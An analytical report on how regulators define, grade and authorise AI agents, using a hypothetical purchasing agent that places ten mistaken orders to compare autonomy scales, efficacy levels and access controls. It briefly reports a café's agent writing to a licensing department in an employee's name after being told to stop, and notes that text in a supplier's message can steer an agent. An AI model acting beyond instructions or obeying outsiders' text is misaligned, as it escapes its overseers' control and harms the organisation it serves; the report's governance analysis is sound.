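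The study also distinguishes autonomy, the capacity to act without direct human involvement, from agency, which involves formulating goals independently, reasoning over the long term and adapting strategically. A thermostat can operate on its own, but it cannot reason about goals. The purchasing agent was autonomous when it placed ten orders without approval, but an employee had given it the goal of restocking, so it showed little agency in the OECD's sense. The OECD's definition of an AI agent requires some autonomy but doesn't mention independent goal formulation, so an AI agent can have very little agency. A reader who assumes that every AI agent has a lot of agency will probably overestimate what the software does.

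The study describes four levels of autonomy. A system may only make recommendations, act only if a person approves, act unless a person stops it, or act without any human involvement. The purchasing agent was at the highest level for any order up to 5,000 euros. It would drop two levels if the harness held each order until a buyer approved it.

Definitions also affect estimates of how many people use agents. The study draws on a survey with more than 49,000 responses by Stack Overflow, a question-and-answer site for programmers. About half of respondents used AI agents in their work or planned to. The survey described agents as software that can operate "with minimal to no direct human intervention". A programmer whose agent asks permission before changing each file might reasonably have answered no, though the OECD's definition would probably include that agent.

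### Other official descriptions

Several regulators and standards bodies have published their own descriptions, and they differ more than the OECD's counts suggest. *Agentic AI* (Darous, 2026), written for the French data protection authority, compares the wording of European descriptions. These include ones from the European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), which oversees how EU institutions handle personal data, from the UK's Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), and from Spain's data protection authority, the AEPD. The ICO and the UK's regulators for competition, financial services and communications form the Digital Regulation Cooperation Forum (DRCF). The four regulators say that their joint paper, *The Future of Agentic AI* (2026), should not be taken as an indication of policy. Singapore published a framework for agentic AI in January 2026. Raji and Bashir (2026) quote its definition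 in *Towards Agentic AI Governance* and believe it is the first formal framework on the subject. In the United States, NIST's *What is agentic AI?* gives a short description.

| Text | AI agent | Agentic AI | Binding? |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | No definition; an agent is normally an "AI system" | No definition | Yes |
| California AB 316 | No definition; an agent is normally "artificial intelligence" | No definition | Yes |
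| OECD study | Perceives and acts on its environment with a degree of autonomy, using tools as needed | Several coordinated agents that pursue complex objectives over extended periods | No |
| European Commission FAQ | Processes input from its environment and executes actions that may affect it | Sometimes means a more sophisticated configuration of several agents | No |
| EDPS | A single system that can perform certain tasks autonomously | "goes further by coordinating multiple agents" | No |
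| AEPD | An AI system that "uses language models to achieve objectives" | "one or more agents implementing different reasoning patterns" | No |
| ICO | Software that performs tasks "with varying levels of sophistication and autonomy" | Language models or other foundation models integrated with tools | No |
| DRCF | "Increasingly autonomous AI services that can directly impact real-world environments" | "Systems of AI agents that behave and interact autonomously" | No |
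| Singapore's framework | No agreed definition, but usually "some degree of independent planning and action taking" | Systems that use AI agents to "plan across multiple steps" towards specified objectives | No |
| NIST | No separate definition | Systems that make decisions independently, learn from interactions and adapt | No |

Public bodies disagree about how many agents make a system agentic. Inria (2026), the French research institute for computing, lists coordination between several agents as a characteristic shared by all the definitions it quotes. The EDPS, the OECD and the DRCF do describe agentic AI this way, but one agent can be enough for the AEPD, and NIST doesn't mention a number. The purchasing agent by itself is therefore agentic AI under the AEPD's definition and probably under NIST's, but not under the EDPS's.

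Suppose the firm that built the purchasing agent splits it in two, so that one agent chooses the product and another places the order. The pair would be much closer to the EDPS's description of agentic AI, although the wholesaler's limits would be the same and the pair could place the same ten orders. It can also be unclear how many agents there are. Arbel, Goldstein and Salib (2026) point out in *How to Count AIs* that what looks like a single agent is often a group of running copies based on several models. In their imagined example, a home assistant makes seventeen copies of itself to improve a slow internet connection, and it's hard to say whether the household then has one agent or eighteen.

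The definitions also differ on whether an agent must contain a language model. One of Darous's examples of an older kind of agent is a robot vacuum cleaner that senses obstacles and steers around them. It fits the Commission's description because it processes input from its environment and takes actions that affect the room, but it falls outside the AEPD's if it contains no language model. The DRCF deliberately includes agents without language models, because it asks whether a service can take in data, make decisions and carry out actions.

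This difference would matter more to the wholesaler if it replaced the purchasing agent with a forecasting program that is trained on past sales and places orders itself. The program could spend as much on the wrong goods, but it wouldn't be an agent under the AEPD's definition because it has no language model.

The DRCF's paper is not entirely clear about where the boundary between agents and other systems lies. According to the paper, an assistant that only looks up current prices is not an agent, even if it fetches them from a live database. It becomes one when it uses the prices in a cycle of planning and acting to complete a task. But the paper also includes recommender systems among the technologies that agents can use, and many of these only choose what to show on a page. Such a system "can directly impact real-world environments" only if changing what people see counts as a direct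 impact.

### The case against these definitions

Osmond and Jego argue that official descriptions of AI agents lead regulators to focus on the wrong features. They compared eleven texts with technical documentation from six companies, including Anthropic, Google and OpenAI. Nine of the texts come from public bodies, and the other two are an academic working paper and a press release from the Bank of Singapore. Osmond and Jego argue that a system is agentic because of how people have built it, specifically the loop around the model and the tools connected to it. They call the harness that runs the loop the orchestration code. They think most of the risk comes from this code and the permissions that developers give it.

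They criticize the G7, a group of large advanced economies, among others. Its principles single out "the most advanced foundation models and generative AI systems" for scrutiny, which they say confuses a model's capability with its ability to act. A leading model that only writes text has no agency in their sense, while a smaller, older one is highly agentic if it runs in a loop and can change a database. The purchasing agent example supports their view. The wholesaler could prevent unwanted orders by withdrawing write access, whereas a weaker model might only confuse product codes more often.

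Osmond and Jego also object to language that humanises software. A Commission report on the agentic AI landscape attributes "judgment calls" to these systems, and guidance from the government of New South Wales describes agents that "perceive, plan, reason, decide, learn and act autonomously". Osmond and Jego reply that a language model predicts text. They fear that officials who read such descriptions will try to regulate the software's supposed judgement and neglect the access that people gave it. For example, the ICO warns that an agent might have access to more personal data than it needs, but Osmond and Jego reply that this happens because a developer failed to restrict the access.

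Osmond and Jego make a similar point about memory. The New South Wales guidance describes agents as learning continuously and remembering past actions so that they improve. But in most deployed agents, the model's weights stay fixed, and the apparent memory is stored text that other software retrieves and adds to the context. Osmond and Jego worry that a law might require a company to certify its agent again whenever the agent "learns", even though the model hasn't changed. Meanwhile, perhaps nobody would examine what the software stores and when it retrieves it. They also reject the idea that autonomy comes in levels.

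They are right that permissions deserve attention. The ten orders went through because the agent had a tool for ordering and a limit that ignored the total, and an investigator can check both without a theory of machine reasoning. They are less convincing when they write that an agent's behaviour is strictly bounded by its system prompt, the standing instructions at the start of the context, as well as by its permissions. When they discuss a proposal for agents that check their own actions against treaties, they object that relying on a model to restrain itself is only "advanced prompt engineering" and not a structural constraint. That objection seems right, but it applies equally to the system prompt, because an instruction only makes some outputs less likely. The café's agent, for example, wrote to the licensing department in an employee's name after being told to stop. Removing a tool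 stops the harness from carrying out any output that depends on it.

The point about memory also has limits. If the software stores a note that one supplier's tape is good value, the agent may buy from that supplier next month even though the model's weights haven't changed. A regulator who cares about what the agent buys would have good reason to want a new test.

Osmond and Jego blame many of these faults on the absence of engineers when officials write definitions. The OECD's 2026 study is evidence against this explanation. Its contributors included the computer scientist Stuart Russell, co-author of the textbook with the broad perceive-and-act definition, and Francesca Rossi of IBM. Yet according to PPC Land, the study describes agentic systems as moving towards "deliberative reasoning" and generally reserves "agentic AI" for several coordinated agents. Osmond and Jego use similar language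 in their own proposed definition, which describes an agentic system as "autonomously perceiving context, planning, and executing multi-step actions". Such words are convenient and do little harm if a text explains them, as the Australian government report on multi-agent systems does with "plans".

The survey is also out of date on two of the bodies it criticises. Its assessment of Singapore is based on a 2020 framework for AI in general, although Singapore's framework for agentic AI appeared more than two months before the survey. Its assessment of NIST is based on a 2023 framework. NIST's *AI Agent Standards Initiative* (2026) began in February and will produce voluntary guidelines. It also includes research on how agents identify and authenticate themselves, which is directly relevant to the access controls that Osmond and Jego say regulators neglect.

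### The case for broad definitions

Supporters of broad definitions can answer that a law can cover agents without describing how they work. The law firm Steptoe's guide, *AI Agents Navigating Emerging Risks and Compliance Challenges Under EU Law*, describes the AI Act as technology-neutral, meaning it applies to AI systems whatever their architecture. Such a definition should last longer, because legislators don't have to amend it whenever engineers change their methods. Osmond and Jego complain that the OECD's definition of an AI system predates today's agents. But the Commission now relies on nearly the same wording to bring those agents under the AI Act, which suggests the definition has aged fairly well.

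Precise definitions can exclude things by accident. The AEPD's definition refers to language models, so it leaves out the wholesaler's forecasting program. Osmond and Jego propose a definition in which agentic systems act "through access to tools, external systems, and other agents". Read literally, this would exclude a single agent with no others to call on, although they criticise the EDPS for the same exclusion.

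The UK's regulators also rely on existing law. In the DRCF's paper, all four agree that the rules they already enforce apply to agents, and that an agent's autonomy does not reduce an organisation's responsibility for complying. A single shopping assistant could raise questions of data protection, network security, financial regulation, online safety and consumer law, whether it consists of one agent or several.

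Osmond and Jego warn that reserving "agentic AI" for groups of agents in effect creates an exemption for single agents that can do just as much damage. This is mostly a future risk, because the EDPS's description isn't law and the AI Act doesn't use the term. If a legislature copied the description into a statute and attached duties to it, a company might avoid those duties by using one agent to do the work of several.

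A broad law can cover an agent without making clear who has to do what. The AI Act gives separate duties to providers, who develop AI systems, and deployers, who use them. Osmond and Jego argue that this division breaks down when a company takes a freely available model, runs it in a loop and connects it to a live database, because the company has then created the system's ability to act. But according to AAIF's *The EU AI Act and the New Rules for Building AI Agents*, a company that builds an agent and launches it under its own name may count as its provider, even if another company trained the model. A deployer can also become a provider by substantially changing a high-risk system, or by changing a system's purpose so that it becomes high-risk.

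The firm that built the purchasing agent would therefore probably be its provider and the wholesaler its deployer, while the model's developer would have separate duties for the model. If the wholesaler's own staff had built the agent, the wholesaler could be both provider and deployer. These roles determine which duties each company had before the ten orders were placed, if the Act imposes any for that use, but not whose mistake led to the orders. *AI Agents Under EU Law* (2026) takes a position between the two sides, arguing that the existing framework addresses the problems of agents in principle but that applying it in practice needs dedicated analysis.

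A law can define AI systems broadly and still set precise technical duties for companies whose systems can spend money or change records. Data protection law already works somewhat like this. It requires organisations to use only the personal data they need for a particular purpose, which for an agent largely means limiting which databases it can open. The DRCF recommends clear thresholds for when an agent must ask a person before proceeding. The OECD study suggests that future work could classify systems by their access to tools and their capacity to influence their environment. A threshold on the total value of a day's orders would have held back the purchasing agent's second order, and would apply equally to the forecasting program and the reorder script.

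## How can an agent's power to change its environment be graded?

Most definitions would count the wholesaler's purchasing agent, the software that runs the café in Stockholm and a driverless taxi as AI agents. They don't show a regulator which of these needs continuous monitoring and which needs only a spending limit and an occasional check. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel warn that applying the same standard to very different agents will create needless obstacles for some and dangerous gaps in the oversight of others. They compare an AI financial adviser that can only recommend trades with one that executes transactions worth millions of dollars. A law still has to define whom it covers, but grades can help legislators decide how much to require of them.

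### Four dimensions

Kasirzadeh and Gabriel grade agents on four dimensions, each with levels from 0 to 5. Autonomy is the capacity to act without outside direction or control, and they adapt its levels from a scale for self-driving cars. At level A.1, a system performs one automated task while its principal directly oversees everything else. At A.3, it does most tasks but needs the principal's input for critical decisions. At A.4, it can do everything in certain circumstances, and at A.5 it needs no oversight. Efficacy is the ability to perceive an environment and have a causal effect on it.

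Goal complexity depends on how many steps a goal takes, how many choices it involves and whether the agent has to balance several aims. Turning off a light is a simple goal, while choosing the right interest rate for a national economy is a complex one. Generality is the range of tasks an agent can do well, from a single game to all human cognitive work.

The dimensions inform different decisions. More autonomy calls for closer monitoring, so a periodic review may be enough for an agent at A.1, while one at A.4 may need continuous monitoring and a way to override it. Efficacy indicates how much harm the agent could do. Goal complexity affects how easy it is to check the agent's work. An evaluator can compare a summary with one that a person wrote, but a long plan that trades off several aims is much harder to judge. Generality helps show whether rules for one industry will be enough.

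The first four rows of this table are Kasirzadeh and Gabriel's own profiles, and the last applies their levels to the purchasing agent.

| System | Autonomy | Efficacy | Goal complexity | Generality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaGo, which plays the board game Go | A.3 | E.1 | GC.2 | G.1 |
| ChatGPT-3.5 without tools | A.2 | E.2 | GC.3 | G.3 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet with tools | A.3 | E.3 | GC.4 | G.3 |
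| Waymo driverless car | A.4 | E.4 | GC.4 | G.2 |
| Purchasing agent | A.4 | E.2 to E.4 | GC.2 | G.1 |

The purchasing agent is at A.4 because it can do the whole job as long as each order stays within 5,000 euros. Its generality is low because the wholesaler's tools confine it to one task, although the language model inside it could do many others. The two language models in the table are from 2022 and 2024, and newer ones are far more capable, so the comparison between systems matters more than the exact levels. AlphaGo has more autonomy than ChatGPT-3.5 but less efficacy, because it can't affect anything outside a game of Go. A single score for how "agentic" each system is would hide this difference.

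### The efficacy matrix

Kasirzadeh and Gabriel call this power efficacy, and grade it by combining how much an agent can change with how consequential its environment is. An agent may only observe, or its impact may be constrained (local, temporary and limited), intermediate (substantial and lasting) or comprehensive (close to full control). A simulated environment has strict boundaries, and people can often reset it. In a mediated environment, the agent influences the outside world only through human intermediaries. In a physical environment, it handles physical objects directly.

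| Impact | Simulated | Mediated | Physical |
|---|---|---|---|
| Comprehensive | E.3 | E.4 | E.5 |
| Intermediate | E.2 | E.3 | E.4 |
| Constrained | E.1 | E.2 | E.3 |
| None (the agent only observes) | E.0 | E.0 | E.0 |

Above the bottom row, each level is the sum of two scores. Constrained, intermediate and comprehensive impact score 1, 2 and 3, and simulated, mediated and physical environments score 0, 1 and 2. An agent with intermediate impact in a mediated environment scores 2 + 1, or E.3. The bottom row doesn't follow the sum, because an agent that changes nothing has no efficacy even in a physical environment.

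Adding the environment and impact scores gives a step up in either one the same weight, so complete control of a simulation gets the same E.3 as a small effect on the physical world. This seems too high for the simulation, unless the agent can escape from it. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel present the levels as heuristics and accept that particular uses may need different weights for the three environments.

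### Software that moves money

The purchasing agent is difficult to place in the matrix. A single order of 4,800 euros for tape that the wholesaler can return probably has a constrained impact. Ten orders that commit 48,000 euros could have an intermediate impact, especially on a small company. The spending limit doesn't determine which level applies because it covers each order separately.

Choosing the column is harder. The agent placed its orders without a human intermediary, so its environment doesn't seem to be mediated. But Kasirzadeh and Gabriel also count an environment as mediated if people have to turn the agent's outputs into physical effects, and the supplier's workers still have to pack and load the goods. If the supplier replaced those workers with robots, the agent's environment might become physical, even though the wholesaler had changed nothing and owed the same amount.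 A bank transfer is harder still to place, because it can happen without any human intermediary or tangible object, and it isn't a simulation. Depending on how one reads the categories, the purchasing agent could be anywhere from E.2 to E.4.

Kasirzadeh and Gabriel's profile of Claude 3.5 Sonnet doesn't resolve this. They place the model at E.3 and describe it as "acting primarily via a mediated environment", while noting that it can shape the world more directly through API calls, the instructions that programs send to one another. An API call that takes effect without a person's involvement doesn't meet their definition of mediated action. They seem to use the mediated column for most of what software does outside a simulation. ChatGPT-3.5, which can only write to people, is then just one level below a model that can operate other software. The matrix also has no obvious column for the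 financial adviser that executes trades, even though they cite the difference between recommending and executing as one reason to grade efficacy.

Their more general criteria distinguish environments by whether changes persist, whether anyone can reverse them and how they affect others. A live payment system is more like a road than a game on all three. The matrix could therefore have another column for live digital systems, such as bank accounts and company databases, that an agent can change without a person in between. If this column had the same weight as the physical one, the purchasing agent would be graded E.3 or E.4.

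In *Autonomy and Agency in Agentic AI*, Safin and Balta (2026) largely avoid the problem by grading what an agent's tools can do. By "agency" they mean what a system can perceive and affect, which is close to efficacy. At their first level, a model can only work on text that somebody supplies. The second level adds safe local tools, such as a program that checks a form for missing fields, and the third adds read-only access to outside sources. At the fourth level, an agent can make changes that are easy to undo, such as creating a draft, and at the fifth it can make changes that are hard to undo, such as payments. The purchasing agent is at the fifth level if its orders bind the wholesaler, and would be at the fourth if it could create only draft orders. This scale is easier to apply than the matrix, but it ignores the size of a change, so an agent that can spend five euros and one that can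 spend five million could both be at the top level.

### Empowerment as a measure

Instead of relying on judgement, researchers might calculate an agent's impact. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel suggest a quantity called empowerment, which Klyubin and colleagues proposed in 2005. It is an agent's capacity to influence its own future sensory inputs through its actions. In information theory, this is the largest amount of information that the agent's choice of action can carry into what it later observes:

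```
empowerment = maximum over p(a) of I(A; S')

A      the agent's action
S'     what the agent observes afterwards
p(a)   how often the agent chooses each action
I      mutual information: how much knowing A reveals about S'
```

If an agent has four possible actions and each reliably leads to a different observation, its empowerment is log₂ 4, or 2 bits. If two of the actions lead to the same observation, only three outcomes are distinguishable, and empowerment falls to log₂ 3, about 1.6 bits. If all four actions lead to the same observation, empowerment is zero.

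Kasirzadeh and Gabriel grade impact on a scale from 0 to 1, where 0 means the agent can only observe. They call impact "constrained" below 0.33, "intermediate" from 0.33 to 0.67, and "comprehensive" above 0.67. They don't explain how to convert bits to this scale, which would require dividing by a maximum.

Empowerment also doesn't measure what a regulator wants to know, because it counts the outcomes an agent can tell apart, however little they matter to anyone else. A program that can set an icon to any of 1,024 colours and check the result has an empowerment of 10 bits. Another program that can only choose whether to place a single order worth 48,000 euros has at most 1 bit.

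Empowerment also leaves out effects that the agent can't observe. If the wholesaler stopped sending order confirmations and stock figures to the purchasing agent, the agent's empowerment could fall almost to zero while its orders still reached the supplier. The agent would probably be more dangerous, since missing records of earlier purchases may have caused the repeated orders in Stockholm. Empowerment might help a developer compare two versions of an agent in the same test environment, but it would be a poor basis for a legal threshold.

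### Scales of autonomy

Several organizations and researchers have published scales of autonomy that measure different things. Feng and colleagues base theirs on the role an agent leaves to its user. In a purchase, for example, a user acting as an operator plans the purchase and asks the agent for help with single steps. A collaborator shares the work with the agent and can take over at any point. A consultant gives preferences and feedback while the agent plans and does the work. An approver gets involved only when the agent is stuck or needs consent for a consequential action. An observer can read the activity log and switch the agent off, but can't otherwise change what it does. The same model with the same tools could run at any of these levels, which is why Feng and colleagues call autonomy a design decision.

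The OECD's *Framework for the Classification of AI Systems* (2022) sets out four levels, which run from only recommending to acting without any human involvement. It based them on a typology from aviation.

The World Economic Forum, which brings together business and government leaders, defines autonomy differently in *AI Agents in Action* (2025), as the capacity to decide when and how to act towards a goal. It distinguishes this from automation, the reliable execution of predefined functions. The paper grades "authority" separately, from read-only access to full administrative control. A robot vacuum cleaner has medium autonomy, because it finds its own way around a home, but low authority, because it can only sense, move and clean. A later Forum guide with the same main title (2026) extends authority to making binding commitments for an organisation. Authority then covers both what the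 software can technically do and what the organisation has entitled it to do, which may differ.

The next table applies the four scales to three of the wholesaler's options. The placements are judgements. The OECD's scale would cover the reorder script only if the script counted as an AI system.

| Scale | What it grades | Purchasing agent as deployed | Same agent, with a buyer approving each order | Reorder script |
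|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kasirzadeh and Gabriel | How much the system can do without its principal | A.4 | A.3 | A.1 |
| Feng and colleagues | The role left to the user | Approver or observer, depending on whether it can stop to ask for help | Approver | Observer |
| OECD | Whether a person decides before the system acts | High | Low | High |
| World Economic Forum | How freely the system decides what to do | Medium to high | Slightly lower | Low |

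The script comes near the bottom of two scales and at the top of the other two. It runs without anyone's involvement, but it does one thing and decides nothing. A rule that applied only to systems with "high autonomy" would therefore be unclear unless it named the scale. *Defining AI Agents* (2026), a survey of ways to classify and test agents, states that fully autonomous agents are not yet in operation. This is plausible if full autonomy means performing every task without oversight, as it does at Kasirzadeh and Gabriel's top level. But ordinary software that acts without anyone's approval can already reach the highest level on the OECD's scale.

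Even when people use the same scale, they disagree about where to place a system. The OECD tested its framework in a survey in which 151 respondents each classified one of seven systems. When they chose among three possible answers for a system's level of autonomy, their answers were consistent only 56% of the time on average. Respondents agreed more about AlphaGo Zero, which has one clear task, than about an online shop's recommendation engine. The OECD itself does not seem to have applied the levels strictly. In a presentation of the framework, it rated the language model GPT-3 as having "low" autonomy because a person has to act on its text (OECD, 2022), but that description better fits the framework's lowest level, no autonomy.

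A test might be more reliable than a questionnaire. Feng and colleagues propose running an agent on a set of tasks without help, then repeating the tasks with more and more user involvement until the agent reaches a required success rate. The least involvement needed to reach that rate determines the agent's level. An independent body could use the results to issue a certificate stating the highest level at which the agent may operate, and the developer would have to renew it after changing the agent's tools or environment.

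But this test partly measures skill. An agent that fails without help because it picks the wrong tape would get a lower level, just like one designed to wait for approval. Feng and colleagues argue that capability and autonomy should be measured separately, so an evaluator would also need to record why the agent needed help.

### High autonomy with little power, and the reverse

The wholesaler could raise the agent's limit from 5,000 to 50,000 euros per order without changing its level on any of the four autonomy scales, because the agent would need the same amount of human involvement. Each order could then do ten times as much damage. Conversely, requiring a buyer's approval would lower the agent's autonomy on most of the scales without changing what an approved order does.

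Safin and Balta give one example of an agent with high autonomy and little power to change its environment, and one of the reverse. The first continuously scans new legislation and posts briefings to an internal dashboard, but cannot alter any official record. The second, which they call a "supertool", can update a database or send a formal notice, but only when a human operator triggers each step. They consider both designs workable. As autonomy rises, people have fewer chances to correct errors, so designers need to limit what the agent can do. Safin and Balta illustrate this trade-off with a sketch and do not claim a formula for it. An agent that runs a whole procurement process while a person merely monitors it is high on both dimensions, and the wholesaler has in effect deployed a small agent of this kind. They expect such agents to face the greatest technical and legal barriers.

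A low autonomy level can also be a warning sign. *Agents of Chaos* (2026) describes agents that send email, run commands on a computer and manage files. The paper places them at level 2 on a scale from 0 to 5, because they cannot reliably recognise when a task exceeds their competence and hand it over to a person. The low level doesn't mean that anyone is supervising them closely. A regulator who relaxed the rules for every agent below level 3 would be relaxing them for some that particularly need limits on their tools.

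Mitchell, Ghosh and colleagues (2025) argue in *Fully Autonomous AI Agents Should Not be Developed* that the risks to people increase as users give up more control. This is convincing when two agents have the same tools, but less so when their tools differ, since the agent that scans legislation may be safer running all night than a supertool with a careless operator. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel also regard full autonomy as undesirable, but make an exception for a system whose efficacy is wholly contained and whose capabilities are limited and reliably aligned with what people want. Feng and colleagues would consider full autonomy for closed test environments, and perhaps for tasks so complex that a user's intervention would make the results worse.

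### Does autonomy come in degrees?

Osmond and Jego, who trace agency to the loop and tools around a model, think all these scales are mistaken because a language model and an agent differ in kind. Turning a model into an agent means building new software around it, but a scale that runs from a chatbot to a purchasing agent implies that the two differ only in how much a human is involved.

The wholesaler's choices partly support this argument. Suppose one system can only draft orders, while another can place them once a buyer clicks "approve". The OECD's scale puts them one level apart, and in both cases a person decides whether the wholesaler buys anything. But changing one setting could make the second system fully automatic, while the first would need a new connection to the ordering system. A regulator who looked only at the current level of human involvement would miss this difference.

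Autonomy can still vary by degree once the loop exists. Osmond and Jego describe autonomy as the absence of a human confirmation step between the model's output and its execution. The wholesaler could require confirmation for every order, for orders above 1,000 euros, for any order after the first on a given day, or for none. The loop is the same in each case, but the agent does a different share of the work alone. Tool access varies too, from reading a catalogue to paying invoices. Osmond and Jego also call one system "highly agentic" and attribute "very limited real-world agency" to another, which suggests that they have some idea of degree in mind.

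The two views are compatible if regulators use them for different purposes. A system either has a loop and tools that can change something or it does not, and an inspector can check this in its code. How many actions need confirmation and what the tools can reach are matters of degree, and the deployer can change both at any time. Osmond and Jego's objection is strongest against scales that combine all of this into one number. If a law covered only systems at level 4 or 5 on such a scale, it could create the exemption for single agents that they warn of.

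### Reversibility, speed and scale

Kasirzadeh and Gabriel suggest that speed of action, scale of impact and reversibility could improve their matrix. For the purchasing agent, these might matter more than the choice between "mediated" and "physical". If the supplier accepts cancellations for 24 hours, somebody who notices the ten orders the same afternoon can undo nearly all the damage. The supplier may refuse to take the tape back, though, if it carries the wholesaler's printed logo. Safin and Balta point out that reversibility depends on the action and the practical cost of undoing it, not on who authorised it. A buyer's approval makes a mistaken order less likely, but an approved order for printed tape is just as hard to cancel. The World Economic Forum advises organisations to begin with tasks where errors have minor consequences and are reversible.

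Speed determines how much can go wrong before anyone reacts. An agent that places one order a day, each within the 5,000-euro limit, can commit at most 5,000 euros between daily checks. If it places one order a minute and somebody checks every hour, it can commit 60 × 5,000 = 300,000 euros between checks. The agent has the same tools, limit and position in the matrix in both cases. A cancellation period also helps only if it lasts longer than people take to notice the problem, so a grade for reversibility would have to take speed into account.

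An agent can do more harm when many organisations use it. Suppose a thousand wholesalers use the same purchasing agent, and an update to its model makes it confuse two product codes. If each wholesaler loses 48,000 euros, the total is 48 million, though an assessment of any one deployment would show only a modest risk. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel note that an agent's efficacy can rise sharply when companies build it into services with hundreds of millions of users. The World Economic Forum warns of a similar problem within one organisation, where many agents may share a model and therefore a weakness. Each wholesaler can grade its own agent by its tools and limits, but probably only the developer or a regulator knows how many copies are running.

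## How is an agent given permission to act, and how is it limited?

Wholesalers running identical copies of the purchasing agent could face very different risks, because each wholesaler decides what its copy can access and how much it can spend. Companies mostly set these limits with the same kinds of controls they already use for employees and ordinary programs. These controls are good at keeping an agent out of the payroll database but much worse at making sure it buys what somebody wanted.

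### Ability, permission and authority

The purchasing agent's tools determine what it can do. If the ordering tool accepts any quantity, the agent can submit an order for a million euros' worth of tape. Its permissions, meaning what the technical controls allow, are narrower, because the ordering system rejects any order above 5,000 euros. Its authority, meaning what it is entitled to do on the wholesaler's behalf, is narrower still. The employee asked it to restock, which did not entitle it to buy ten loads of something else, although the law has its own tests for whether such orders bind the wholesaler.

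The wholesaler's wishes may be more specific still. An agent could stay within its authority but choose the supplier the buyers like least. It could also get the wanted result by exceeding its authority, for example by filling the shelves with tape from a supplier the company had decided to stop using. Zhou and Zhang (2026) therefore warn in *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* that completing a task does not show that an agent stayed within its authority.

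### From an employee's access to an order

Suppose the employee who wants tape has an account that can read stock levels and place orders. Before the agent can use some of that access, the wholesaler registers it under its own identity, with a named owner and a list of permitted tools. If the agent logged in as the employee instead, the ordering system could not tell the agent's orders from the employee's, and the agent could do everything the employee can, perhaps including changing a supplier's bank details. Ibrahim and Li (2026), in *Overlaying Governance*, argue that agents should have a distinct identity and act only when a user has delegated something to them.

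The agent's software also needs a credential, which is data that proves to another system who is asking or what access they have. The simplest kind is an API key, a secret string that works for whoever holds it. It is usually better to use a token issued under OAuth, a standard that lets people give an application limited access to their accounts without sharing a password. The employee signs in and approves the access, and a server issues a token with an expiry time and a scope, which lists the operations the token covers. Intermediary software can hold the token so that it never enters the model's context.

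When the model writes an instruction to place an order, the harness sends the order along with the token. The ordering system checks both, accepts or refuses the order, and writes a log entry. Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues (2026), in *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents*, a review of 89 sources, stress that the model's choice of a tool is only a proposal. Separate software has to decide whether to allow it. For one of the ten bad orders, the whole sequence might look like this:

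```
Identity     purchasing agent, registered to the head of purchasing
Acting for   the employee who asked it to restock
Scope        read stock; read catalogues; place orders up to 5,000 euros each
Expiry       one hour after issue
Tool call    order product 7741 from supplier A for 4,800 euros
Check        token valid; ordering is in scope; 4,800 is below 5,000
Log entry    time, agent, order, "accepted"
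```

Every check succeeded, but product 7741 is not packing tape.

### Least privilege

Least privilege is the principle that a person or program should have only the access its task requires. Surapani and colleagues apply it to agents at several levels. The purchasing agent might have a tool for placing orders but none for paying invoices, and the harness might make the ordering tool available only after a stock check. The ordering system could accept only certain suppliers and quantities, and the stock database could return only figures for packing supplies.

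This is harder to do for an agent than for the reorder script. A programmer knows exactly which records the script reads, whereas people use agents partly because agents can work out steps that nobody listed. Developers are therefore tempted to grant broad access at the start, though they could grant little and add more when a step needs it. The July 2026 version of the Model Context Protocol, a specification for connecting models to tools, supports this by letting a service reject a request when the agent's access scope is too narrow. The agent's software can then ask for a wider scope, but somebody still has to decide whether it is justified.

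The access a task needs also depends on how the agent does it. Zhou and Zhang describe an assistant that could prepare a report by processing approved records locally or by sending a larger dataset to an outside service. The second plan may need every permission it includes, even though the report could be prepared without them. Zhou and Zhang would have the agent first look for an adequate plan that stays within its current permissions, and ask for more access only if it finds none. A company that only trims the permissions of whatever plan the agent proposes could miss a less intrusive way of doing the job.

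Tight limits can also stop an agent from doing its job. An ordering system that refused every purchase would never buy the wrong goods, but it would be useless. Surapani and colleagues note that studies almost always leave out how often a control blocks legitimate work, which makes it difficult to know whether a strict control is useful.

### Scopes, purposes and budgets

A scope usually names an operation and a kind of resource. "Read files" lets an agent open files but doesn't specify which task they are for, who the agent may send them to or when the task ends. An agent with this scope can read a stock list to count tape, but it can also read staff contracts if they are in the same folder. "Orders up to 5,000 euros" similarly lets an agent order 4,800 euros' worth of tape, printer ink or garden furniture, any number of times.

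A cumulative budget fixes the last of these problems. Suppose the wholesaler keeps the limit on each order and adds a budget of 10,000 euros for the whole task. The first order brings the total to 4,800 euros and the second to 9,600. The third would bring it to 14,400, so the ordering system rejects it and the other seven, and the wholesaler has committed 9,600 euros instead of 48,000.

But it has still spent 9,600 euros on the wrong goods. The budget limits the size of the loss without checking whether the purchases make sense. It could also block a legitimate purchase: if the wholesaler needed three orders of tape at 4,000 euros each before a busy season, the third would bring the total to 12,000 euros and the ordering system would refuse it. Other controls catch other parts of the problem:

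| Control | Effect on the ten orders | What it still allows |
|---|---|---|
| 5,000 euros per order | None | Any number of smaller orders |
| 10,000 euros for the task | Stops the third and all later orders | 9,600 euros' worth of the wrong goods |
| List of permitted products | Stops all ten, if product 7741 is not on the list | Far too much of a permitted product |
| One open order per product | Stops the second and all later orders | One wrong order |
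| Token expires after an hour | None, if the agent works quickly | Any number of orders within the hour |

A list of products comes closest to expressing a purpose. The OAuth extension Rich Authorization Requests can include details such as the product, supplier and maximum price in the authorization itself. This helps only if somebody fills in the right details and the ordering system can interpret them.

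A budget also works only if spending is counted correctly. If the supplier's website times out, the agent may not know whether its order went through. If it counts the order as failed, it frees money that the wholesaler may already owe. Zhou and Zhang recommend reserving part of the limit before each purchase and keeping it reserved until the outcome is known. A retry should have the same identifier as the first attempt, so that the supplier can recognise a duplicate. These techniques are standard, but they depend on the retry repeating the original request. An agent may respond to a timeout by splitting the order in two or trying another supplier, and the new requests would not match the old identifier.

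### The confused deputy

Suppose a trainee who is not entitled to buy anything asks the purchasing agent for a 900-euro laptop. The agent has a valid token and the price is below its limit, so the ordering system accepts the order. The trainee has in effect used the agent's permissions. Computer scientists call this the confused deputy problem. A program with more access than the person it serves uses that access for that person because it cannot determine whose authority should apply.

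The problem is much older than language models, but Surapani and colleagues think agents recreate it on a large scale. An agent may hold the company's credentials, act for many employees and read text from outsiders, all in one context. A sentence in a supplier's message can therefore influence what the agent does, even though the supplier has no right to instruct it. Better authentication would not help, because the agent's identity and token are genuine.

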